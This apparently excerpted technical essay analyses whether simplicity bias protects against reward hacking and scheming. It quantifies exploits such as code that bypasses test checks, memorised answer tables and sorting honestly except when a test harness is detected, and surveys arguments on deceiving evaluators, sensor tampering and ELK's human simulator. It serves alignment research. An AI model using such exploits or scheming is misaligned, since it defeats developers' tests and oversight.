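A version of the sorting example shows where the numbers could come from. In it, a model learns to predict whether a checker will accept a list as correctly sorted. The checker has a bug that makes it reject every sorted list containing a repeated number, and such lists make up 2% of the training examples. The intended solution predicts acceptance whenever the list is in order. The exploit adds a clause about repeated numbers to reproduce the bug. Suppose this clause takes 200 bits to specify.

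The intended rule disagrees with the checker 2% of the time. The best it can do is to put 98% probability on its own answer, which costs 0.029 bits when it agrees with the checker and 5.64 bits when it does not. The average is

$$-0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 0.141 \text{ bits per example.}$$

The exploit predicts every label and pays nothing, so it draws level after $200/0.141$, or about 1,400 examples.

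The odds change abruptly, from around 70,000 to one against the exploit at 1,300 examples to about 4,600 to one in its favour at 1,500. A training set that is tiny by modern standards is therefore enough to outweigh an initial bias of 200 bits, a factor of about $10^{60}$.

Simplicity bias protects against random errors in a training objective much more than against systematic ones, because a systematic error can be described once and then exploited indefinitely. The checker's error is systematic. If it instead rejected a random 2% of lists, no short clause could predict which ones. A model could still memorise the rejected lists, but specifying them would take about 0.141 bits per example, so memorising would gain it nothing.

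The true crossover may well differ. If $a$ in the bound is less than 1, each extra bit counts for less and the exploit overtakes the intended rule sooner. This learner also tolerates errors, whereas Mingard and colleagues trained their networks until they fit every label. A network trained that way cannot learn the intended rule alone once its training data include a mislabelled example, and with a 2% error rate the first one appears after about 50 examples on average. From then on, the alternative to the exploit is the intended rule plus a list of memorised exceptions.

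### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning there may be no labels to predict, but a KL penalty makes a similar calculation possible. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting policy gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ its probability after training, and $r(y)$ its reward. Training with the penalty maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

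where $\beta$ sets how much it costs to move away from the starting policy. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot help, so the marginal value of probability,

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta,$$

must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the exact sense in which the starting policy acts as a prior and the reward as evidence, as Belrose and Pope put it in their footnote.

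Now let an exploit start at one in a million and score 1, while every honest attempt scores 0.5. The final odds of the exploit against honest work are

$$10^{-6} \times e^{0.5/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.05$ the exponential is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the odds of the exploit are about 0.02. The exploit has become 22,000 times more likely but still appears in only about one answer in 50. Halving the penalty to $\beta = 0.025$ raises the exponential to $e^{20}$ and the odds to about 485 to one in favour of the exploit, so it appears in nearly every answer. The odds are even at a $\beta$ of about 0.036.

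If the exploit scores the same as honest work, the exponential is $e^0 = 1$ whatever the value of $\beta$, and the exploit stays at one in a million. If the exploit scores higher, the prior protects against it only if the developers have made the penalty large enough for the gap in score, which they may not know about.

Developers also have a reason to keep the KL penalty small, since it limits improvement of every kind. At DeepSeek's weight of 0.001, an exploit that started with a probability of one in a million would become as likely as honest work if it earned only about 0.014 more reward. This figure is a rough guide, because DeepSeek rescales rewards and updates the reference policy during training, which changes the calculation.

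### Starting probability and simplicity

The bound on $P(f)$ connects probability to complexity in an untrained network. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts instead from a policy that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and what that policy is likely to write depends heavily on what people have written. The one-in-a-million probability is therefore not a reliable measure of how complicated the exploit is.

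For example, a language model may be able to recite a long, well-known software licence word for word, but it will almost never produce a particular string of twelve random letters, even though the string is far shorter. Similarly, an elaborate exploit that programmers have often discussed may start out more probable than a one-line exploit that nobody has thought of.

One can still convert the starting probability into bits. The result, which we can call the exploit's *added description length*, is the information needed to pick out the exploit given everything the model has already learned. For a probability of one in a million, it is about 20 bits. A complicated behaviour can have a smaller added description length than a simple one if the model is more familiar with it. So if a model rarely tries an exploit at the start of training, this is evidence that the exploit is unfamiliar to it,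 but only weak evidence that the exploit is complex. Changing the training text or the instructions could change the starting probability a lot without changing the exploit's complexity.

### Training has to find the exploit first

The formula for the KL penalty describes the best possible policy, and training won't get there if the model never samples the exploit. If an exploit has probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ attempts is

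$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each attempt has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 100,000 attempts, and a 99.995% chance in 10 million. If training draws 16 answers to each question, as DeepSeek's did, 100,000 attempts cover 6,250 questions and 10 million cover 625,000.

An exploit must appear more than once to become common. Suppose each appearance leads to an update that doubles the exploit's probability. The first appearance takes a million attempts on average, the second half a million more, the third a quarter of a million, and so on. The exploit would then become common after roughly two million attempts, half of them spent waiting for its first appearance. A developer watching the average reward would see almost no sign of it for most of that period.

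A low starting probability can therefore protect a short run, even when the exploit scores much higher. But the protection weakens if there are many exploits. If there are a thousand, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a given attempt, about one attempt in a thousand will contain an exploit, and a run of 100,000 attempts will include about a hundred such attempts.

The probabilities also change as training goes on. In the comment under Byrnes's post, Marks worried that deception might emerge suddenly in larger models, because training can only favour tricking an overseer once the model can do it well. A model may regularly try an exploit that its predecessor would almost never have tried.

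### Good priors and bad rewards

Marks's main objection in that comment applies whatever the exact numbers are. He worried that models trained to produce answers that look good to human evaluators would learn to deceive the evaluators, for instance by introducing subtle errors that lead to too high a score, or by tampering with the sensors the evaluators rely on. He had this case in mind when he wrote that good priors will not help against a reward that favours the wrong goal. He could make this objection while agreeing that human values are easy to learn and that networks have helpful biases.

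In the same comment, Marks agreed that inductive bias matters in a case where two goals score equally. Suppose a model has learned that its evaluators press a thumbs-up button during training exactly when they are happy. The model might come to value their happiness or the pressing of the button, and either would earn the same rewards. Marks did not think it obvious that the bias would favour happiness, because both ideas seem about equally simple for a model with a lot of knowledge about the world.

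He allowed one exception to his objection, early stopping, in which developers end training after the model has learned to be helpful but before it has learned to deceive. He said he would want a stronger case that the model's alignment would be robust enough by then for developers to be happy to stop.

In the buggy checker example, such a case would have to establish that the intended rule is short enough to be the best explanation of the data at some stage. Suppose the checker accepts about half of all lists, so that a model that guesses needs one bit per example. If the intended rule takes 500 bits to describe, it overtakes guessing after about 580 examples and stays ahead of the exploit until about 1,400. Developers who stop between those points get the intended rule. But if the intended rule takes 2,000 bits, it would need about 2,330 examples to overtake guessing, while the exploit,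 which then takes 2,200 bits, needs only 2,200. The intended rule is then never the best explanation, so there is no right time to stop. In this example, such a time exists only if the intended rule takes fewer than about 1,200 bits.

So early stopping works best when the intended behaviour is easy to learn, as Pope and Belrose claim human values are. Developers also need to know roughly when to stop, and the training score helps little because it keeps improving as the model moves from the intended rule to the exploit.

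The online argument over the strength of the bias leads to a similar conclusion. The participant who called the bias real but too weak was arguing with a critic who thought it wrong to present alignment as hard just because a great many functions fit the training data. The critic still agreed that the situation was dangerous, but attributed the danger to the choice of data and rewards, since developers who use a reward model that accidentally reinforces the wrong things will get more of them. Another participant added that behaviour that looks weird and complicated to people could be simple in a way they had not noticed. None of them relied on simplicity bias to correct a faulty reward, and the calculations suggest that they were right, because even a bias of hundreds of bits is too weak when the flaw is consistent and there is enough training.

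### Cotra's challenge and local search

The burden of proof is also in dispute. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) considers a powerful model that developers train on a wide variety of tasks with human feedback. She worries that such a model will "play the training game", which means doing whatever scores best, including deceiving its evaluators when that raises its score. In the piece's *Appendices* on the blog Cold Takes, she discusses what evidence would change her mind. She argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to understand "a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal".

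She would become more optimistic if people made such claims and turned out to be right often enough, in different domains. They would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red. Then they would describe a reward that favours using it, such as one for approaching red objects, and predict that the model will instead do some other particular thing, such as approaching purple objects, because that is more natural for gradient descent.

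This is a demanding but fair test of the claim that simplicity protects against higher-scoring exploits. An optimist would have to predict in advance that a model will leave reward uncollected because the behaviour that earns it is too complex by some stated measure. Experiments with two equally good solutions do not meet this test, because choosing either one gives up no reward. Cotra did not expect much from experiments on the models of the time, which she thought lacked the creativity and self-awareness to play the training game. She compared such experiments to aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether arriving humans will be dangerous.

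A commenter tried to supply the missing argument. Gradient descent is a local search, so it moves through a series of slightly different policies rather than jumping straight to the best one. If abilities also grow gradually, a model that manipulates people well must develop from one that manipulates them badly. Developers could catch and penalise the clumsy manipulator, for example by staging opportunities to cheat or using unusually careful evaluators at random intervals. If clumsy manipulation scores worse than no manipulation, gradient descent will train the model out of manipulating before it becomes skilled. The commenter admitted that this would take a deliberate effort that almost nobody was making, and would not have wanted the future to depend on the assumption.

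Other commenters found two weaknesses. First, an ability can grow continuously but still very fast, especially in a model with memory, which learns a lot between weight updates. Second, a model can become good at manipulation without ever making clumsy attempts at it. It could learn psychology and persuasion from harmless tasks, such as correcting people's misunderstandings of science, while occasionally considering deception and rejecting it as too risky. By the time it tries deception, it may already be good at it. This assumes that the model is actually planning to get reward, an assumption that the commenter who suggested this possibility found hard to judge.

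With ordinary exploits, a lot depends on how the score treats partial success. Under the reward scale from the sorting example, a table with nine of the ten answers gets −0.3, the same as a program that passes no tests, and a clumsy attempt at tampering that crashes gets −0.6. Tampering therefore has the penalised early stage that the local-search argument depends on. If the developers gave credit for each test passed, the table's score would rise with every entry, so training could build it up one answer at a time.

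The argument has less force once the model is able to write the finished exploit, even very rarely. Suppose it writes the exploit with probability $p$, for reward $r_E$, and otherwise works honestly for reward $r_H$. Its average reward is $p\,r_E + (1-p)\,r_H$, which rises steadily with $p$ whenever the exploit scores higher. There is no bad intermediate policy to get past, because a policy that cheats slightly more often always does slightly better. What slows training down is that the slope is so gentle at first. Measured against the log-odds of the exploit, it is

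$$p(1-p)(r_E - r_H).$$

With a gap of 0.5, that is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ when the exploit's probability is one in a million, and 0.125 when it is one half. Local search can keep a model from learning exploits that require passing through penalised stages, but it only delays exploits the model can already produce.

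## Are exploits more complex than intended behaviour?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that the exploit takes more bits to describe than the intended solution. If it takes fewer, simplicity bias favours the exploit, and any higher score the exploit earns adds to its advantage. The optimistic argument therefore depends on this premise more than on any other. GenProg's empty list already shows that the premise doesn't hold for every exploit, but it may still hold for some kinds.

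### The sorting task in bits

Suppose that the sorting rule from the earlier example takes 400 bits to describe, that the table of answers takes 60 bits for each test, and that a piece of code which bypasses the checks takes 50 bits. These sizes are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. With $n$ tests,

$$K_{\text{rule}} = 400, \qquad K_{\text{table}} = 60n, \qquad K_{\text{bypass}} = 50.$$

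With six tests, the table takes 360 bits and is shorter than the 400-bit rule. With seven, the table takes 420 bits, and from then on the rule is shorter. If every extra bit halves a function's probability, the 20-bit difference at seven tests makes the rule about a million times as probable as the table. At ten tests, the rule is 200 bits shorter.

The bypass takes 50 bits however many tests there are, so it is always 350 bits shorter than the rule and, by the same reckoning, about $10^{105}$ times as probable. Adding tests lengthens a memorised table, which has to store something about each one, but it doesn't lengthen an exploit that works the same way on every test. More data therefore prevents memorised exploits but not compact ones, and the success of neural networks at generalising from large datasets is evidence only about memorised exploits.

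Developers can also change the ranking by changing what the tests check or by making the bypass longer. A thousand more tests like GenProg's would still have accepted the empty list, but a single check that the output contains the same numbers as the input would have rejected it. If each safeguard around the checks adds 50 bits of workaround to the bypass, the eighth brings it to 450 bits, and the sorting rule is then the shortest of the three. This assumes that each safeguard needs its own workaround, since one trick that disabled all eight could stay short. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the particular tests and safeguards.

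### Exploits that skip the task and exploits that add to it

The bypass is short because it replaces sorting with one easy act, much as the office-cleaning robot closes its eyes instead of cleaning. The difference in length may well grow as tasks get harder. A program that translates one programming language into another takes far more than 400 bits, while the code that makes a test report success might be no longer than before. Developers may guard the checks better when the task is important, but this protection won't necessarily keep pace with the task's complexity.

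Other exploits contain the whole intended solution and add something to it. For example, a model might sort honestly for users but use the bypass whenever it recognises the test harness. It needs the sorting rule (400 bits), the bypass (50 bits) and some way to recognise the harness (say 80 bits), for a total of 530 bits. Exploits of this kind are, almost by construction, more complex than the intended behaviour. If honest sorting also passes every test, simplicity bias favours the honest model by 130 bits.

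Most accounts of scheming also describe a model that can do the task and has further machinery for deciding when to stop doing it. This may be why the simplicity argument looks more convincing for scheming than for reward hacking, where many of the known examples skip the task altogether.

If the bypass earns full marks on every test, training from scratch gives no advantage to the 530-bit model, because the bypass alone takes 50 bits and adding the sorting rule and the condition doesn't improve the score. The longer policy makes sense mainly for a model that could already sort before this training began. Such a model already contains the 400-bit sorting rule, so only the bits needed for the changes matter.

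### Same ability, different aim

Some policies have the same abilities and differ only in what they use them for. In a comment under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Marks compared a model that values the human's happiness with a model that values someone pressing the thumbs-up button. Both need to understand people, buttons and the connection between them. Marks added that a model can form values around the button only once it knows that the button exists, so the problem could appear suddenly as models become more capable. He also didn't find the comparison with people reassuring, since many people get addicted to things, which looked to him like forming drives around their own reward circuitry.

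How many bits might separate the two aims? Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, made some rough estimates for a related pair, a model that aims to be honest and a schemer with the simplest goal that would motivate scheming. He assumed that a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The concept of honesty then takes up at most

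$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6$$

weights, or a millionth of the network. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty too if it is going to fake it. The concepts are in the network either way, and what differs is which of them guides the model's behaviour.

Carlsmith therefore made a second estimate, of how many weights a network needs for a "pointer", the part that picks out a concept as the thing to pursue. If the model had $2^{50}$ concepts (about $10^{15}$), a 50-bit label could distinguish each one from the rest. With one weight per bit, pointing at a concept of average complexity would take about 50 weights. The schemer's goal might have a shorter label, which could save at most 50 weights. He warned against relying on this picture, and there is no evidence that networks store concepts in anything like a numbered list.

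Carlsmith considers a saving of 50 weights out of a trillion negligible. He finds one reason for a simplicity bias most compelling, which is that a policy that uses fewer weights leaves more for other work that earns reward, and 50 spare weights would add almost no reward. But if each extra bit halves a policy's probability, a policy that is 50 bits simpler is about $10^{15}$ times more likely. Carlsmith declined to assume that training works this way. If it does, the choice between the button and the happiness could depend almost entirely on how the network encodes the two ideas, and nobody knows which of the two those details favour.

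A difference of that size would also be easy to overcome with the right data, since fifty examples that each favoured happiness by one bit would cancel it. In each example, the human would have to be unhappy when someone pressed the button, or happy when no one did, and the developers would have to know this and base the reward on the human's happiness. Marks's example has no such cases, because happiness and button presses had always gone together.

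### What the model already knows

For a model $M$ with any previous training, the relevant measure of a behaviour $B$ is the description length it adds to the model, written $K(B \mid M)$. Training starts from $M$, so the relevant comparison is between $K(E \mid M)$ for the exploit and $K(I \mid M)$ for the intended solution. Carlsmith illustrates this with the Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi, the appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi is probably harder to learn than the idea of pleasure, but it isn't obvious that someone who has learned both needs more machinery to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

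Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, lowers $K(B \mid M)$ for both exploits and intended behaviour, but it can lower one much more than the other. Suppose a pretrained model writes a correct sorting program in half of its attempts and tries the bypass in one attempt in a thousand. Using $-\log_2 p$ to convert these probabilities to bits, the sorting program takes 1 bit to specify and the bypass takes about 10. The bypass is now about 9 bits longer than the sorting program, although it was 350 bits shorter from scratch.

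On an unfamiliar task, the bypass can again be simpler than the honest solution. If the model solves the task honestly only once in 100,000 attempts, the honest solution takes about 17 bits to specify, while the bypass still takes 10 if it is as easy to think of as before. If the instructions also mention how the checks work, the model may try the bypass one time in ten, and the bypass then takes only about 3 bits.

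Pope and Belrose's claim that human values are easy to learn is most plausible if it refers to the description length those values add to what a model has already learned, since a model trained on a large part of what people have written has already learned from many examples of them. The same text also describes cheating in exams, gaming performance targets and disabling tests, so exploits may add little length too. The premise that exploits are more complex than intended behaviour therefore holds best for ordinary work that people have often described doing properly, and worst for new and difficult work that a well-known trick can imitate.

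### Elaborate behaviour from a short policy

A policy doesn't have to contain a list of steps to carry out an exploit that seems convoluted. For example, a model might study the code that scores it, find an unusual flaw, plant a file that takes advantage of the flaw and then edit the log. A complete list of these steps would be long, and the list for the next task would be different. Instead of such lists, the policy may contain a disposition to find out what raises the score and do it, together with a general ability to plan that it also uses for honest work.

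Suppose the disposition takes 30 bits on top of the planning ability, and each finished plan takes 2,000 bits to write out. Storing plans for a hundred tasks would take 200,000 bits, while the disposition would still take 30. A commenter on the counting essay used chess as an example. You could describe a chess program with a giant table of its moves in each position, or you could say that it is trying to win, which is far shorter and makes similar predictions. So we can't infer much about a policy's complexity from how complicated its exploit looks.

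Belrose and Pope answer this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They doubt that networks develop a "goal slot", a separate place for a goal that a general planning engine then pursues. They argue that training a whole network for a particular task is usually better than assembling it from reusable modules. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully flexible engine can't take shortcuts that suit only one task, and has to keep information that is useless for the current goal in case another goal needs it. On their view, an AI learns a collection of habits triggered by particular contexts, which people may or may not find convenient to summarize as a goal. Training would then have no 30-bit disposition to find, and would have to build score-seeking one habit at a time.

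Carlsmith makes a similar argument, which he calls "not your passion". He imagines two people of equal ability who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the pay at the end so that he can make paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first, whose tastes and rules of thumb all concern bricks. By analogy, a model that works out each time why it should do well might do worse than one whose habits are already about the task. He calls the argument fairly speculative and puts little weight on it. It also counts more against schemers than against models that seek reward for its own sake, because those models are already focused on what training rewards.

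Both arguments are strongest when training covers a narrow range of tasks, because the model then has only a few habits to learn. When developers train one model on thousands of different tasks, many of them new to it, a general ability to plan may be simpler than thousands of separate sets of habits. Belrose and Pope also allow that if a model learns from data that illustrate the pursuit of some goal, people can usefully describe the model as pursuing a similar one. A training run that reinforced many different exploits would supply such data.

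### Counting possibilities and measuring simplicity

People sometimes call an outcome simple when they mean only that it is likely. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". In his example, one of a thousand people in a town has committed a murder. "The murderer is a man" may seem simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because it covers more of the suspects and so starts out more probable. A *substantive* claim about simplicity needs a measure that does not refer to probability. Carlsmith discusses two such measures: the length of a program that does what the network does, and the number of weights the network uses to do it. He generally prefers the number of weights, because it avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language and concerns a resource that training has to allocate.

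He suspects that part of the theory behind the bias is trivial, because one can always devise a code that gives short names to whatever functions a random choice of weights makes probable. In that code, simple functions are probable by definition. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues don't have this problem, because their measure of complexity is defined without reference to the weights.

Training may be likely to find an exploit merely because there are so many, even if each one is complex. To test whether exploits are more complex than the intended behaviour, we have to choose a particular exploit and measure its complexity.

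Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, because so many goals would motivate scheming that training could use whichever was simplest. He thinks the advantage is small. He also notes that relying on it heavily has an odd implication. If training selected very strongly for simple goals and nothing else mattered, a model that spent its whole training collecting gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, because that was the simplest goal. He is sceptical of that prediction, and expects a schemer's goal to have more to do with its training.

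In an online exchange about the counting essay, one participant argued that counting and simplicity are really the same argument. A specification that says only "the goal is", and then takes whatever random data comes next in memory, is shorter than one that goes on to say "helpfulness". It is also compatible with far more goals. For programs in a memory of fixed size, the equivalence is exact. If a program needs $k$ of the $N$ bits in a memory, the other $N-k$ bits can take any values, so the program's share of all possible memories is

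$$\frac{2^{N-k}}{2^N} = 2^{-k}.$$

Each bit that a program does not need doubles the number of memories that contain it.

In the sorting task with ten tests and a memory of 1,000 bits, the table uses 600 bits and leaves 400 free, so $2^{400}$ memories contain it. That count includes every variation in what the program returns for lists outside the table, if the free bits determine those outputs. The sorting rule uses 400 bits and leaves 600 free, so $2^{600}$ memories contain it. Counting memories therefore predicts sorting over memorising by a factor of $2^{200}$. The parody in which counting predicts overfitting fails here because it counts functions, whereas this calculation counts ways of storing programs. But the bypass leaves 950 bits free, so $2^{950}$ memories contain it, and the same count predicts the bypass over sorting by a factor of $2^{350}$.

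This calculation is weaker evidence about networks than it seems, because a network's weights are not the bits of a stored program. It corresponds to the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives a program of length $k$ a weight of $2^{-k}$ however long the program takes to run. In a comment on the counting essay, Belrose wrote that she definitely did not have this prior in mind when she spoke of simplicity, and that she was researching the sense in which networks are biased towards simple functions. Her point has some force, because a very short program may need billions of steps, which a network with a fixed number of layers couldn't run. If networks penalise long computations, then counting free bits leaves out part of what makes a policy likely.

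### When computation counts

The main reply to simplicity arguments for scheming also relies on a penalty on computation. Deception takes extra computation, because the deceiver has to track both the truth and the story it is telling. The participant who equated counting with simplicity accepted this as a reason to doubt that schemers will arise, but thought the evidence might be infinitesimal. He added that anyone discussing a powerful AI has already assumed it can deceive and make long-term plans, so it doesn't help to point out that such abilities are unlikely to arise by chance.

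Carlsmith lists the extra work a schemer has to do. It has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. It has to keep checking whether this is a good moment to escape, when its developers may have set traps. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith tries to compare this extra work with the benefit of a simpler goal by imagining a network that performs at most 10,000 operations in sequence each time it runs. If the schemer's first piece of reasoning takes ten of them, it uses 0.1% of the available steps. The simpler goal saves at most a millionth of the weights, or 0.0001%. He guesses that the extra work hurts the schemer more than the simpler goal helps it.

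The comparison is less certain than the figures suggest, since there is no known way to convert between steps and weights. Carlsmith points out that a model with a memory might need to do the reasoning only once, and that a network could do some of it in parallel with the task. He also thinks both effects could easily be outweighed by larger factors, such as how much room the model has to write out its reasoning or how early the developers stop training.

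The reply applies only to exploits that add work to the task, so it doesn't apply to the bypass, which saves work. The table below compares five exploits with the intended solution on all four measures of simplicity, assuming the network does the task itself instead of writing a program. Each cell shows which policy is simpler.

| Exploit | Description length | Depth | Computation time | Low frequency |
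|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | Sorting, from the seventh test | Table | Table | Sorting |
| Bypassing the checks | Bypass | Bypass | Bypass | Bypass |
| Sorting, with a condition for cheating | Sorting | Sorting, or a tie | Sorting | Sorting |
| Same ability with a different aim | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| General planning to raise the score | Often planning | Task habits | Task habits | Unclear |

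Adding a condition for cheating may not require a deeper network, because the network can look for signs of a test while it sorts. The entry for planning under description length assumes that the model can already plan and training covers many tasks.

None of the four measures rates the bypass as more complex than honest sorting, so switching between them cannot show that networks avoid exploits in general. Depth and low frequency, the measures Pope and Belrose rely on, give conflicting results even for the table of answers.

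Carlsmith considers discouraging scheming by putting models under more time pressure or limiting the computation they can use, which should make it harder for a schemer to fit in its extra reasoning. But this remedy may also encourage exploits that save work, because time pressure makes honest work harder when the honest method is slow. In the sorting example, the table scored higher than the best sorting program the model could write because of a time limit.

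### Reporting what is true and predicting what people will believe

Researchers have compared the complexity of one pair of policies unusually carefully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of locks and sensors. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. The danger is a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The forecast then looks fine, although the predictor must in some sense have taken the tampering into account to forecast the picture correctly.

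Christiano and colleagues propose to add a *reporter*, a further part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train it on simple situations, in which people can be confident of the right answer. Two very different reporters would do well. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds there. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and reports that. If the people who label the training data never make mistakes, both reporters give identical answers in training. They come apart later, when a plan fools the camera so well that no person could tell. (If the labels do contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces them.)

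The human simulator is an exploit, but it needn't have any wish to deceive. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) argues that the simulator does its own reasoning about the video, as a person would, rather than wanting to look good to people, and that this could be much simpler than finding the right way to extract the predictor's knowledge. The two reporters therefore arrive at their answers by different computations, whereas Marks's two models use the same abilities for different aims.

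Description length may favour honesty, because the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which this advantage reverses. The size of the human simulator depends on how complicated human understanding is, which stays fixed, but the dictionary may have to grow as the predictor does. If the predictor modelled the world as atoms, the direct translator would need a complicated rule to get from the predictor's variables to the number of people in a room, and it would need a longer rule if the predictor used fields instead.

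Some made-up sizes show how this could happen. The model of human understanding might take a billion bits, and the dictionary 0.1% of the size of the predictor. For a predictor of 100 billion bits, the dictionary takes 100 million, and the direct translator is simpler by a factor of ten. For a predictor of 10 trillion bits, the dictionary takes 10 billion, and the human simulator is simpler by the same factor. If real systems behaved like this, simplicity would favour the honest direct translator in today's experiments and the dishonest human simulator in some later, more capable system. One commenter doubted that the model of human understanding would stay the same size, because developers who can afford a bigger predictor can also give the human evaluators stronger AI assistants, and a simulator would then have to reproduce what assisted humans believe.

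A penalty on computation time gives the direct translator a better chance. The human simulator has to reason through a model of the world for every question, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But the translator may have to consult an enormous number of variables, and the simulator may not need to reason very well to get a perfect score in training. Some questions are also too hard for both reporters, such as those that depend on an encrypted message neither can decode. The penalty therefore helps only if the training questions are hard enough that simulation takes a lot of computation, but direct translation can still answer them with little. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that somebody will find such a set of questions, and they considered this approach more hopeful than any of their earlier ideas.

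"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter that relies on the last stages of the predictor's calculations. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which is calculated at the end, whereas the predictor may have calculated what happens to the diamond much earlier. But suppose that a skilled robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. The predictor would then calculate what people will believe before it calculates whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answered from those predicted beliefs would rely on the earlier calculations, avoid the penalty and say that the diamond was safe.

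The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new proposals, and its *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that could get around one group of them. This reporter treats the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and uses it to pick a possible world that fits the video. Its answers then depend on the predictor's internal state without conveying what the predictor has inferred. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this reporter is also much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

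These counterexamples show that something could happen, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works however the network works internally, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one coherent case in which it fails. They admit that the example with layers of physics isn't very realistic, and Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. Still, one coherent case is enough to show that exploits are not necessarily more complex than honest behaviour.

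Starting from a language model can make both reporters simpler to add. A model that has learned to predict human text has already learned a great deal about what people would believe in a given situation, so the human simulator can mostly reuse what the model has learned. The same model may also represent facts about the world in terms close to ours, which would shorten the dictionary the honest reporter needs. Whether the honest reporter is the smaller addition depends on which effect is larger in the particular model, and we can't tell that from any of the four measures of simplicity without examining the model's internals.

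## Experiments in which two rules fit the training data equally well

Researchers can observe a network's inductive bias without examining its internals by training it on data that two rules fit equally well, then testing it on inputs where the rules give different answers. Belrose and Pope rely on two experiments of roughly this kind, and in both, ordinary training finds the rule the designers wanted. In several other experiments, it finds the wrong rule, apparently for much the same reason.

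### Adding four-digit numbers

The addition network that Belrose and Pope mention comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022), a paper about predicting how performance changes with scale. Caballero and colleagues trained a tiny transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on sets of 144 to 1,008 four-digit addition problems. They repeated the training more than a thousand times at each set size, with different random seeds. For networks trained on 992 problems, they also measured the loss on new problems throughout training.

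There are 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, so the 992 problems cover about one in 100,000 of them. Each pair has 19,999 possible answers. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope calculate that about $2.75 \times 10^{430,096,561}$ functions fit all 992 problems. A function picked at random from these would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts. The trained networks generalise, even though only about one in $10^{185,000,000}$ of these functions gets more than half of all new problems right.

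This is good evidence that a model can learn a rule in training instead of memorising the answers. But memorising is the only obvious alternative to addition in this experiment, since a list of correct sums contains nothing like the bypass in the sorting example. Caballero and colleagues also trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, so they built in some of the bias towards simple functions.

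The loss on new problems also began to fall more steeply once there were around 415 training problems, and the researchers could predict the steep part of the curve only if they had results from runs with at least 720. One would expect some change like this if a table grows with every example and a rule doesn't, but the curve alone doesn't show what the networks had learned before or after the change.

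Networks sometimes memorise the answers to arithmetic problems instead of learning the rule. Teney and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 27, in which sums start again from zero at 27, as hours do at 12 on a clock. With the common ReLU function between layers, some networks never generalised. Others generalised only long after they had fitted the training data, a delay known as *grokking*. So even when a short rule exists, a network can memorise the answers first and rely on them for a long time.

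### Networks trained to fail

Perhaps networks generalise because they can't represent the bad solutions. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, ruled this out by "poisoning" the loss. Write $p_\theta(x,y)$ for the probability that a network gives to the correct label $y$ of an input $x$. They trained networks to minimise

$$\frac{1-\beta}{|\mathcal{D}_t|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}_t} -\log p_\theta(x,y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|\mathcal{D}_p|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}_p} -\log\left[1-p_\theta(x,y)\right].$$

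The first term is the usual loss on the training set $\mathcal{D}_t$. The second covers a separate set of examples, $\mathcal{D}_p$, and is small when the network gets them wrong. The fraction $\beta$ sets how much of each training batch comes from $\mathcal{D}_p$.

On a toy task with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, ordinary training reached perfect accuracy on the training data and 98.5% on new points. Huang and colleagues then started the poisoned training from various stages of that run. Near every starting point, they found networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that classified less than 53% of new points correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network classified 97.1% of new images correctly and a poisoned one 28.2%. The two networks had the same architecture and starting weights, and both fitted the training set perfectly.

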